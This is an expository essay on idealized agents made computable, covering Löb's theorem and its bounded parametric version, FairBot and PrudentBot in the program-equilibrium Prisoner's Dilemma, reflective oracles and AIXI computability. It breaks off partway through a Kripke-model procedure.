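# What idealized models of agents keep when they are made computable: bounded proof search, reflective oracles and logical induction

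## Idealized agents, Löb's theorem and what it means to make them computable

Logicians and game theorists often study agents by writing them as programs or formulas and proving theorems about what they do. Many of these theorems assume the agents can do something no computer can, such as search through every possible proof or consult a black box that answers questions no program can answer. This idealization simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves open how much of each theorem holds for machines with limited time and memory.

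In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proved that two programs with an unlimited search for proofs cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts that both will defect. A real program has to stop searching at some point and act on whatever it has found, so this result doesn't settle whether two real programs would also cooperate.

### Programs that read each other's code

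The game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once between cooperating (C) and defecting (D), with no later round in which to reward or punish. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets one unit more by defecting than by cooperating (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, because each player's defection lowers the other's payoff by two units.

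That argument takes the other player's choice as fixed, but the choice can vary if each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it chooses. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program for this setting that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs, each able to read the other's code, such that neither author gains by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because both authors receive 2, and an author who submits any other program faces defection and receives at most 1.

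CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, but its cooperation is brittle. Critch points out that two copies defect against each other if one has an irrelevant change, such as an added comment. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

CliqueBot's code has to refer to itself, but it can't contain its own full text as a quotation, because it would then be longer than itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 removes this difficulty. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, the theorem is that for every computable rule f that turns program codes into program codes, there is a code n such that program n behaves exactly like program f(n). If f turns each code m into the code of the program "cooperate if the opponent's code is m, otherwise defect", then program n cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is n, so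 it is CliqueBot. Programmers get the same effect with a quine, a program that stores a text once and uses it both as data and as instructions.

The diagonal lemma is the matching tool for sentences of arithmetic. For every property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that the theory proves "B if and only if the sentence with B's code number has property F". Informally, B asserts that B has property F.

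### Löb's theorem and its proof

A more flexible cooperator than CliqueBot would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. Proof is one way to find out what a program does without running it.

Let S be a formal theory such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel's coding assigns a number to every formula and proof, so S can express statements about its own proofs. The sentence "some number encodes a proof of p in S" is written □p. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □p, a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a proof in S, from "S proves p", a claim that people make about S from outside. Beginners tend to confuse the two.

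In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result:

Löb's theorem: if S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

Henkin's sentence is therefore provable. Anyone who accepts S believes that whatever S proves is true, but the theorem implies that S can prove "if S proves p, then p" for a particular sentence p only when it already proves p.

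The proof uses three facts about provability, which Löb isolated in the same paper:

- (a) If S proves A, then S proves □A.
- (b) S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) S proves □A → □□A.

Fact (a) holds because S can check any finished proof by arithmetic. Fact (b) lets S chain two proofs together, and fact (c) is fact (a) stated inside S. The derivation below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Assume that S proves □p → p.

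1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ such that S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). Informally, ψ reads "if this sentence is provable, then p".
2. Apply (a) and (b) to the left-to-right half of step 1: S proves □ψ → □(□ψ → p).
3. Apply (b) to the right-hand side: S proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □p).
4. By (c), S proves □ψ → □□ψ. Combined with step 3, S proves □ψ → □p.
5. By the assumption, □p implies p. So S proves □ψ → p.
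6. The formula in step 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1. So S proves ψ.
7. By (a), S proves □ψ.
8. From steps 5 and 7, S proves p.

The assumption enters only at step 5, so the online post *Löb’s Lemma* splits the argument in two. It first shows, without the assumption, that for any p, S proves that the self-referring sentence ψ is provable exactly when p is. It then uses the assumption to turn that equivalence into a proof of p.

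Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that S does not prove a contradiction, or in other words that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this sentence, then S proves ⊥. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

### FairBot with unlimited search

FairBot is the program that cooperates if S proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Two such programs cooperate, by an argument that Vladimir Slepnev found and Barasz and colleagues published:

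1. From the two programs' code, S proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so S proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".

If S proves only true statements about programs, both FairBots cooperate. FairBot is then also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because S cannot prove the false statement that such an opponent cooperates.

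Most people expect two FairBots to defect against each other. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in the version with a limit on proof length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. People usually reason that one program must prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. Löb's argument avoids this regress because the sentence ψ refers to itself directly.

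The self-fulfilling argument works only for mutual cooperation, although mutual defection can look just as consistent because two FairBots without proofs would both defect. FairBot's rule is to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and proofs of defection play no part in its code.

FairBot's cooperation is also much less brittle than CliqueBot's. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many that search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues give an odd example in which one FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because the argument needs only theorems that both systems share. One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so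 it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting.

The instruction to defect "otherwise" is the idealized part, because a search through all proofs ends only if it succeeds. Against a program that always defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so the search never ends and the instruction to defect never runs. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, where truth represents cooperation and falsity represents defection. A formula is true or false whether or not any procedure can determine which.

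### Oracles and opponents who simulate each other

A cleverer procedure cannot replace the endless search, because a program that could always tell whether S proves a sentence would also solve the halting problem. If a program M halts, S can prove that it halts by writing out the run step by step; if M never halts, a sound S does not prove that it halts. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2005) shows that no program solves the halting problem, using a program that can obtain its own code. Suppose some program h returned 1 for every program that halts and 0 for every program that does not. A program G could run h on G's own code, then loop forever if h returns 1 and stop if h returns 0, so h would be wrong about G.

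To study what machines could do without this barrier, theorists give them an oracle, a black box that a program can query for answers it may be unable to compute. A halting oracle tells whether a given ordinary program halts. With one, FairBot always finishes. It writes a program that searches for the proof it needs and halts only on finding it, asks the oracle whether that program halts, and cooperates if it does and defects if it doesn't.

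Oracles matter even more for agents that predict their opponents directly. The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but if two programs do this to each other, the simulations nest without end and neither program returns an action. Ken Binmore recognized this difficulty in the 1980s, noting that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but not while it must also "participate in the action of the game".

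*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a simple game to show that perfect mutual prediction can be contradictory, which is a deeper problem than looping. In Matching Pennies, each player picks heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the picks match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, each has the other's code, and each predicts the other perfectly. If the first player picks heads, the second foresees this and picks tails. But the first player foresees that and picks tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it picked heads. Assuming that it picked tails leads to a contradiction in the same way, so no amount of computing power would let both players predict each other perfectly.

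A halting oracle does not help if the opponent has one too, because it covers only ordinary programs, and a program with an oracle is not ordinary. The same oracle cannot also cover programs that query it, because a new version of G could query the oracle about itself and do the opposite. An agent with a stronger oracle could predict opponents that have only the weaker one, but not opponents that also have the stronger one.

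Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. In Matching Pennies, each player picks heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues move the randomness into a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

### Degrees of computability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy, according to the oracles needed to solve them. A machine with a halting oracle for one level can solve the problems at the next. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the hierarchy to measure how uncomputable idealized learning agents are. Three of its levels appear below.

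A function is computable if some program returns the correct answer for every input and stops. We write □_k p when p has a proof in S of at most k characters. Whether □_k p holds is computable, because a program can check each of the finitely many texts up to that length.

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising sequence of estimates that approaches the true value from below. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which is designed for prediction. It gives each string x the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits, produces output beginning with x. A program can estimate this probability by running more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding to a total whenever an output begins with x. The total never decreases, but at every stage some input still running might add to it.

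The estimates of a limit-computable function converge, but they may move both up and down, and there is no computable way to tell how close the current one is. For example, the predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1 is the prior probability of x followed by 1, divided by the prior probability of x. The estimates of both probabilities rise towards their true values, so the estimate of their ratio can move up and down before it converges. Leike and Hutter compare a limit computation to an anytime algorithm because one can stop it at any time and take the current answer, without knowing whether it has run long enough.

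An ordinary computer can approximate only limit-computable functions, and some well-known ideals are not limit-computable. AIXI is an agent that plans for maximum reward using a mixture, similar to Solomonoff's prior, over all lower semicomputable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that it is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can have the same expected reward, and improving estimates never settle whether they are tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best does not need to settle this. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent by making that change and reformulating the definition of long-run value. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical work. This is a minimal standard, since an answer whose error is unknown at every finite time may be of little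 use to someone who has to act.

A computable agent may also be far from feasible to run, since computability requires only that its program eventually finish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even restricted classes of computable functions contain some that grow far too fast to evaluate in practice. The agents of Critch and colleagues search for proofs by going through all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters. The order of search does not affect whether a proof exists, but if the right proof happened to come first, the agents would find it in a fraction of a second. A bound on proof length is therefore separate from a bound on running time, and a result can satisfy one bound while far exceeding the other.

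### Four fates of an ideal result

When a computable agent takes the place of an ideal one, the original theorem can meet one of four fates.

- It can survive with a stated bound, so that someone can name an amount of proof length or time that suffices. Critch and colleagues estimate that a fully rigorous proof that an always-defecting program defects takes no more than a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, so a search of that length finds it. FairBot's safety is cheaper still. FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of up to k characters, is unexploitable for every k, because a short search in a sound system turns up no more false theorems than a long one.
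- It can survive for all large enough bounds, where a theorem guarantees that a threshold exists without saying where it lies. Cooperation between two copies of FairBot_k belongs here, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch developed. In September 2026 Levine still listed an explicit threshold, for a specific proof system, as an open problem.
- It can survive only in the limit. The agent's behavior or beliefs converge on the ideal, with no guarantee at any particular time. The near-optimal version of AIXI is one case. Many of the guarantees for logical inductors, which are computable processes that put prices on unproved sentences, are of this kind too.
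- It can fail. No ordinary program approximates exact AIXI even in the limit, and perfect mutual prediction in Matching Pennies is impossible for deterministic players however much computing power they have.

It is not always clear in advance whether a theorem will still hold when its agents are made computable. Barasz and colleagues proved their results for unlimited agents and wrote that all their tools have equally useful bounded versions, so that every theorem carries over with the right parameters. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues called the approach highly promising but said it was still unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to give bounded versions of all the agents Barasz and colleagues had described.

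## Two programs that cooperate after a bounded proof search

FairBot_k searches for a proof in S, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call the same program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and write it out in Python. The search always ends, so the program can actually defect when there is no such proof, whereas an unbounded search would run forever.

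When two copies of this program play each other, each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k. For large k, both find such a proof and cooperate. Nearly all the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked expected both programs to defect, because they thought the regress of proofs about proofs would exhaust the search.

Critch and colleagues discuss two other mistakes people can make in predicting the outcome. One is to work upwards from small values of k, as someone used to repeated games might. This fails because FairBot_k never considers a copy with a lower limit, so there is no first case to build on. The other is to conclude that nothing settles the outcome because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Both programs are deterministic and halt, so only one outcome can occur, and it depends on whether S has a proof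 of at most k characters that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k.

### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

To apply to FairBot_k, a bounded version of Löb's theorem needs more than a limit on the length of proofs. Löb's theorem is about a single sentence p, but FairBot_k's code contains the limit k, so the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" changes whenever k changes and gets longer as k grows. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch gives this as the reason why earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák on the lengths of consistency proofs did not quite settle the matter. Several people had told Critch that they expected bounded agents to cooperate too, but Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious of the claim.

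Critch (2016) proves a theorem about all values of k at once. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that never decreases and grows fast enough, in a sense explained below. In subscripts, f is short for f(k).

By the parametric bounded Löb theorem, if S proves that □_f p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

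For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and f(k) is k. S can prove the theorem's assumption from the program's code, because if a proof of p(k) with at most k characters exists, the search finds it and the program cooperates. The theorem then implies that S proves p(k) for every k above the threshold. If S is sound, the two programs therefore cooperate for every such k. Since FairBot_k cooperates only after a successful search, a proof of p(k) with at most k characters must then exist.

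The theorem depends on some assumptions about the proof system, which Critch and colleagues list as typical of real ones:

- S can express every computable function, so it can make statements about programs.
- S can write the number k in about lg k characters, where lg k is the base-2 logarithm, roughly the number of binary digits in k. If S wrote numbers as rows of strokes, k alone would take k characters, and FairBot_k could not even state what it wants to prove.
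- S allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof. A proof can then introduce a long expression, such as a program's source code, once and refer to it by a short name afterwards.
- S can check its own proofs at a known cost. Critch expresses this cost as a proof expansion function e. If S proves a sentence A in n characters, then S also proves, in at most e(n) characters, that A has a proof of n characters. S must be able to prove this fact about itself as well.

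The last assumption determines how fast f has to grow. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed e(c·lg k). Critch and colleagues take e(n) to be a fixed multiple of n, because a program can check proofs in realistic systems in linear time. Then f(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, and f(k) = k does. If checking a proof of n characters took 2^n characters, e(c·lg k) would be k^c, which exceeds k when c is above 1, and the theorem would not apply to FairBot_k.

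Read literally, the notation in Critch and colleagues requires f(k) to exceed c·lg k for only one constant c, which is too weak if f grows very slowly. Suppose f(k) is always smaller than the number of characters needed to write k. Then no sentence that mentions k has a proof that fits in f(k) characters, and S can prove this. S could therefore verify the theorem's assumption even for the false sentence k ≠ k, and the theorem would wrongly imply that S proves k ≠ k. This problem doesn't affect FairBot_k, because its f(k) is k.

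### The proof, step by step

The bounded proof follows the classical one but also tracks proof lengths. It starts with a computable function g that grows faster than every multiple of lg k, but slowly enough that e(g(k)) stays well below f(k). We write h(k) for e(g(k)). For FairBot_k, if the checking bound e is linear, g(k) can be a small fixed fraction of k. The constant c below is large enough to cover the length that writing k and a few connecting lines adds to any step.

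1. In the classical proof, the self-referring sentence ψ reads "if this sentence is provable, then p". The parametric diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) that leaves k open, such that S proves, for every k, ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)). Informally, ψ(k) reads "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". One formula serves for every k, so S needs only one proof of the equivalence, and the length of that proof doesn't grow with k.

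2. The left-to-right half of the equivalence is ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)). To use it for a particular k, S takes the general proof and puts in the numeral for k. The classical proof ignores the cost of this step. Here it is at most c·lg k characters.

3. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Joining it to the text from step 2 gives a proof of □_g ψ(k) → p(k) with at most g(k) + c·lg k characters. In the classical proof, S can chain any two proofs together. In the bounded one, it also has to add their lengths.

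4. On the same supposition, S can check the proof of ψ(k). The sentence □_g ψ(k) therefore has a proof of its own, with at most h(k) characters. This replaces the classical fact that □ψ implies □□ψ, and it is usually the most expensive step.

5. Joining the proofs from steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of p(k) with at most g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k characters. S can carry out this whole argument itself, so S proves that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) has a proof of at most this combined length.

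6. The combined length has to fit within f(k), which gives the inequality g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k ≤ f(k). It holds for every k above some number k₁, because of how fast f grows. For these k, the theorem's assumption turns the short proof of p(k) into p(k) itself. So S proves □_g ψ(k) → p(k) for every k > k₁. The classical proof needs no such inequality, because a proof of p of any length will do.

7. The formula □_g ψ(k) → p(k) is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1. So S proves ψ(k) for every k > k₁. This proof is a single finished text, with some fixed length N.

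8. For a particular k, putting in the numeral gives a proof of ψ(k) with at most N + c·lg k characters. The classical argument would conclude at once that ψ is provable. Here the proof also has to fit within the limit that ψ(k) mentions, so N + c·lg k ≤ g(k) must hold. It does for every k above some threshold k̂, because g outgrows every multiple of lg k. S can confirm this for all these k together, by checking the text of length N once and working out how much a numeral adds.

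9. By step 8, □_g ψ(k) holds for every k > k̂. By step 6, it implies p(k). So S proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

The two inequalities require g to be large enough for the proof of ψ(k) to fit, but small enough that such a proof can be checked within f(k). Both can be satisfied when k is large.

Step 6 requires the inequality to be a theorem of S, but for a complicated f it could be true without S being able to prove it. Levine reports that in July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the theorem and proposed a repair, and that Critch corrected the hypothesis on July 28. Levine's September list of open problems still includes establishing, for a specific system, the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. In November, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gave a computer-checked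 proof of the theorem for one concrete system, in which the resources needed for checking may grow polynomially instead of linearly.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has published the real constants for two copies of FairBot_k, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the inequalities. Suppose the core proof in step 7 has 10,000 characters, checking a proof inside S takes ten times its length, and c is 100. Let k be one million, so lg k is about 20, and let g(k) be one twentieth of k.

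| Quantity | Characters |
|---|---|
| Core proof, N | 10,000 |
| Writing k and connecting lines, c·lg k | 2,000 |
| Limit mentioned in ψ(k), g(k) | 50,000 |
| Checking a proof of that length, h(k) | 500,000 |
| Search limit, f(k) = k | 1,000,000 |

A proof of ψ(k) takes 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000 characters, which is less than 50,000. A proof of cooperation then takes at most 50,000 + 500,000 + 2,000 = 552,000 characters, which is less than a million. Because both lengths are within these bounds, each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates.

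With k = 100,000, no choice of g works. A proof of ψ(k) would take about 11,700 characters, so g(k) would have to be at least that large. Checking a proof of that length would take about 117,000 characters, which is more than k. With these constants, the argument starts to work when k is about 130,000. Below that, the argument doesn't show whether the programs cooperate, since a different, shorter proof might exist. When k is very small, the programs defect. For example, two copies of FairBot_10 defect because a proof contains the sentence it proves, so no proof of cooperation fits into ten characters.

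The threshold is sensitive to the number of characters needed to check a proof. If checking a proof of n characters took n³ characters and the other constants stayed the same, the threshold would rise from about 130,000 to almost three trillion. Levine asks how much longer the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than the proof of its assumption. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let someone calculate the search limit that two given programs need. Levine also suggests starting more modestly, by running bounded proof searches for two specific agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

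Another worry is that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic also hold in non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, an object can count as a proof even though, seen from outside the model, it has infinitely many lines. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, argues that an agent reasoning in first-order logic cannot rule out that it is working in a non-standard model. The threshold might then be one of the extra elements, which no real program would ever reach.

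This objection is mistaken about where k̂ comes from. The proof obtains k̂ from the length of an actual finite text, so k̂ is an ordinary number. We can write it as a numeral in a sentence that S proves, whereas non-standard elements have no numerals. Whether FairBot_k cooperates at a given ordinary k is also a finite computation, with the same result in every model. Stevens could still worry that an ordinary number can be far too large to use.

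### How long the search takes

The Python code of Critch and colleagues builds its strings from 100 printable characters, so the example's million-character limit allows 10^2,000,000 strings of that length. A computer that checked 10^18 strings per second would need about 10^1,999,982 seconds to check them all, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Even if the search stopped at the example's 552,000-character proof, it could have to check about 10^1,104,000 strings first.

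The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so the programs need not go through the strings alphabetically. They could use heuristics to try promising candidates first, as real theorem-proving software does. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs implemented this way could cooperate on a retail computer, and they list building them as an open problem.

The astronomical running time is therefore specific to one search method. A better method still requires someone to find the proof or write a heuristic that finds it, and the right proof depends on the details of both programs. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that the more freedom programmers have in how they write their agents, the longer verification takes.

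### Cooperation between unlike programs

Two opponents can differ in their limits on proof length as well as in programming language. If FairBot_n's limit n is vastly larger than FairBot_m's limit m, a proof about FairBot_n may be too long for FairBot_m simply because FairBot_n's code is long. Critch solves this by giving each agent extra proof length that depends on the size of its opponent.

Let G be an increasing function. An agent A_k is G-fair if S proves that A_k cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(L) characters that the opponent cooperates with A_k. Here L is the length of the opponent's code. Critch proves that if G grows fast enough relative to the resources needed to check proofs, then for any two G-fair agents A_k and B_k there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate for all m and n above r, even if m and n are very different.

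The reasoning is close to that for identical copies. Let p(m, n) be the sentence "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other". A short enough proof of p(m, n) can be extended slightly to prove that each agent cooperates. The limits k + G(L) are large enough to allow for writing both m and n, so each agent's fairness applies and both cooperate. p(m, n) is therefore self-fulfilling, and a version of the bounded Löb argument proves it for large m and n.

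G-fairness concerns only what an agent does when a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. A program that always cooperates is therefore G-fair, so G-fairness does not protect an agent against defectors. FairBot_k is protected because it defects if it finds no proof and because S is sound.

Critch and colleagues give an example of cooperation between agents with different rules, CIMCIC and DUPOC. CIMCIC, short for "Cooperate if My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent", searches for a proof of that conditional statement. When two CIMCICs play each other, a few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof of the conditional. If the proof of mutual cooperation has at most k/2 characters, and k is large enough for the extra lines to fit in the other half, both agents find the proof they need. This satisfies the theorem's assumption with f(k) equal to k/2, rounded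 down, so two CIMCICs cooperate for large k. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason. Choosing an f smaller than k leaves room for the few lines of reasoning that such agents need beyond the proof of the outcome.

To get a DUPOC to cooperate, an opponent must be legible as well as cooperative. If the opponent's code is so tangled that no proof of its cooperation fits within the limit, the DUPOC defects and the opponent loses out, even though it cooperates. Critch and colleagues find the legibility requirement attractive because it rewards programmers for writing agents that others can verify. They leave open under what conditions a population that includes DUPOCs would evolve until every agent rewarded legible cooperation.

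### Comparison with tests for identical code

When k is above the threshold, two copies of FairBot_k form a program equilibrium in which each player receives 2. A player who switched to another program could receive 3 only if that program defected while FairBot_k cooperated, which soundness rules out. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), the published version of Critch's paper, emphasizes that this outperforms both Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow recommendations that depend on a shared random signal. Such recommendations don't help in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is told to cooperate still gains by defecting.

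Tennenholtz had already found a cooperative program equilibrium with CliqueBot, and in 2009 Lance Fortnow studied program equilibria in a setting where players lose payoff for taking time to compute. Critch points out that the cooperative equilibria in both works depend on brittle tests for program equality. G-fair agents don't need such a test, so their programmers don't have to agree on a program text in advance, or even know of each other, as long as each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

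CliqueBot, however, only compares two texts, which takes time proportional to their length, and two copies of it cooperate without any threshold. Under Fortnow's rules, an exhaustive search for proofs would use up the gains from cooperation many times over. Authors who can coordinate on one exact program therefore have little reason to use proofs.

Below the threshold, FairBot_k may not be in equilibrium with itself. Suppose k is too small for two copies to prove that they cooperate, but large enough for the simpler proof that CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, does so. Two copies of FairBot_k then defect, and each author receives 1. If one author submits CooperateBot instead, FairBot_k finds the simpler proof and cooperates, and both authors receive 2, so unconditional cooperation is the better choice against FairBot_k.

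### Agents that randomize

Critch and colleagues use a probabilistic DUPOC to test whether this kind of cooperation, which relies on all-or-nothing proofs, still works when the agents' behavior involves chance. The program searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects.

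Let p(k) be the statement that this program cooperates with probability at least q when it plays against a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, the program finds it and cooperates with probability q, which makes p(k) true. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that each copy cooperates with probability q for large k.

How often both copies cooperate depends on how their sources of randomness are related. Each copy defects with probability 1 − q. Mutual cooperation is least likely when the copies never defect at the same time. The probability that at least one defects is then 2(1 − q), so both cooperate with probability 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1. Critch and colleagues state this lower bound for q of at least 0.5, since it is negative below that. If the sources are independent, the probability is q². With q = 0.9, both cooperate with probability at least 0.8, and 0.81 if the sources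 are independent.

The guarantee against exploitation becomes weaker, because with independent randomness and q = 0.9, each copy has a 9% chance of cooperating while the other defects. A sound proof system still ensures that the program is never more likely to cooperate than its opponent is.

Critch and colleagues suggest that similar self-fulfilling cooperation might arise between real institutions or software systems that are only partly visible to each other. The theorem gives limited support for this. Its agents randomize their actions, but each still reads the other's complete code and needs a strict proof about the other's probabilities.

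### The mirror image that defects

CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", reverses FairBot_k's rule. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It seems more lenient than FairBot_k because it cooperates by default. If S is sound, CUPOD also never exploits its opponent, since it defects only against programs that defect against it.

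Yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other for large k. Let p(k) be the sentence "CUPOD_k defects against CUPOD_k". If p(k) has a proof within the limit, the program finds it and defects, which makes p(k) true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) is therefore provable for every k above some threshold. The same argument shows that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, because FairBot_k searches for a proof of cooperation instead of defection.

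A longer search therefore has opposite effects on the two programs. Two copies of FairBot_10 defect because no proof fits into ten characters, but two copies of FairBot with a large enough limit cooperate. Two copies of CUPOD_10 cooperate because they cannot prove anything, but two copies of CUPOD with a large enough limit defect, so each author's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The short search also has a drawback for CUPOD, since CUPOD_10 cooperates with a program that always defects, and CUPOD_10's author then receives 0.

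Critch and colleagues apply this contrast to human institutions. Two organizations may cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal. If each would defect once it could confidently predict that the other would, greater openness could cause both to defect. Organizations with a policy like DUPOC's could instead inspect each other's rules and sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would work without being an enforceable contract, because each organization cooperates once it knows that the other will.

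The mathematical counterpart of this statement would be a proof that refers directly to itself: "this is a proof that both cooperate, so such a proof exists, so both cooperate." Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem can be proved this way, without the less intuitive sentence ψ, but they left the question open in 2022. They advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to consider switching from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies before doing so.

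## Agents that reason from the absence of a proof

FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. To exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot, an agent has to tell them apart. Both would cooperate with the agent, so it has to look at how they treat a third program. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, which always defects, whereas FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because its search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so the agent has to establish that no such proof exists.

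### Modal agents and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues study what they call modal agents. Each one acts on a formula about what S proves. The formula can mention how the opponent acts against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, as long as each mention is inside a □. For example, FairBot's formula is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot).

The boxes ensure that every match has exactly one outcome. A fixed-point theorem of provability logic supplies a solution for any pair of modal agents' formulas, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Without the boxes, an agent could have the rule "cooperate if and only if the opponent defects", which no deterministic agent can follow against its own copy. Modal agents also respond only to behavior. If S proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot isn't a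 modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

PrudentBot is the modal agent that cooperates if two searches both succeed, and otherwise defects:

- The cooperation search looks for a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The DefectBot check looks for a proof in S+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. S+1 is S with the extra axiom that S is consistent.

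Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues show that the reference to a third program is necessary. Suppose an agent X's formula depends only on how its opponent treats X, and S proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then S also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X as well, so X's formula has the same value for both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

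Exploiting CooperateBot may seem unkind, but Barasz and colleagues defend it with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could conclude that the virus is playing CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since it "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

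### Settling a match with a Kripke model

A short calculation determines how these unlimited searches end. It uses a Kripke model, which is a set of possible worlds with a rule about which worlds each one can see. The sentence □p is true at a world if p is true at every world it sees. For provability logic, we can number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each world see only those with smaller numbers. The procedure has three steps:

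1. World 0 sees no other world, so count every □ sentence as true there, even □⊥. Read off each agent's action from its formula.
2. At each later world, count □p as true if p was true at all earlier worlds. Read off the actions again.
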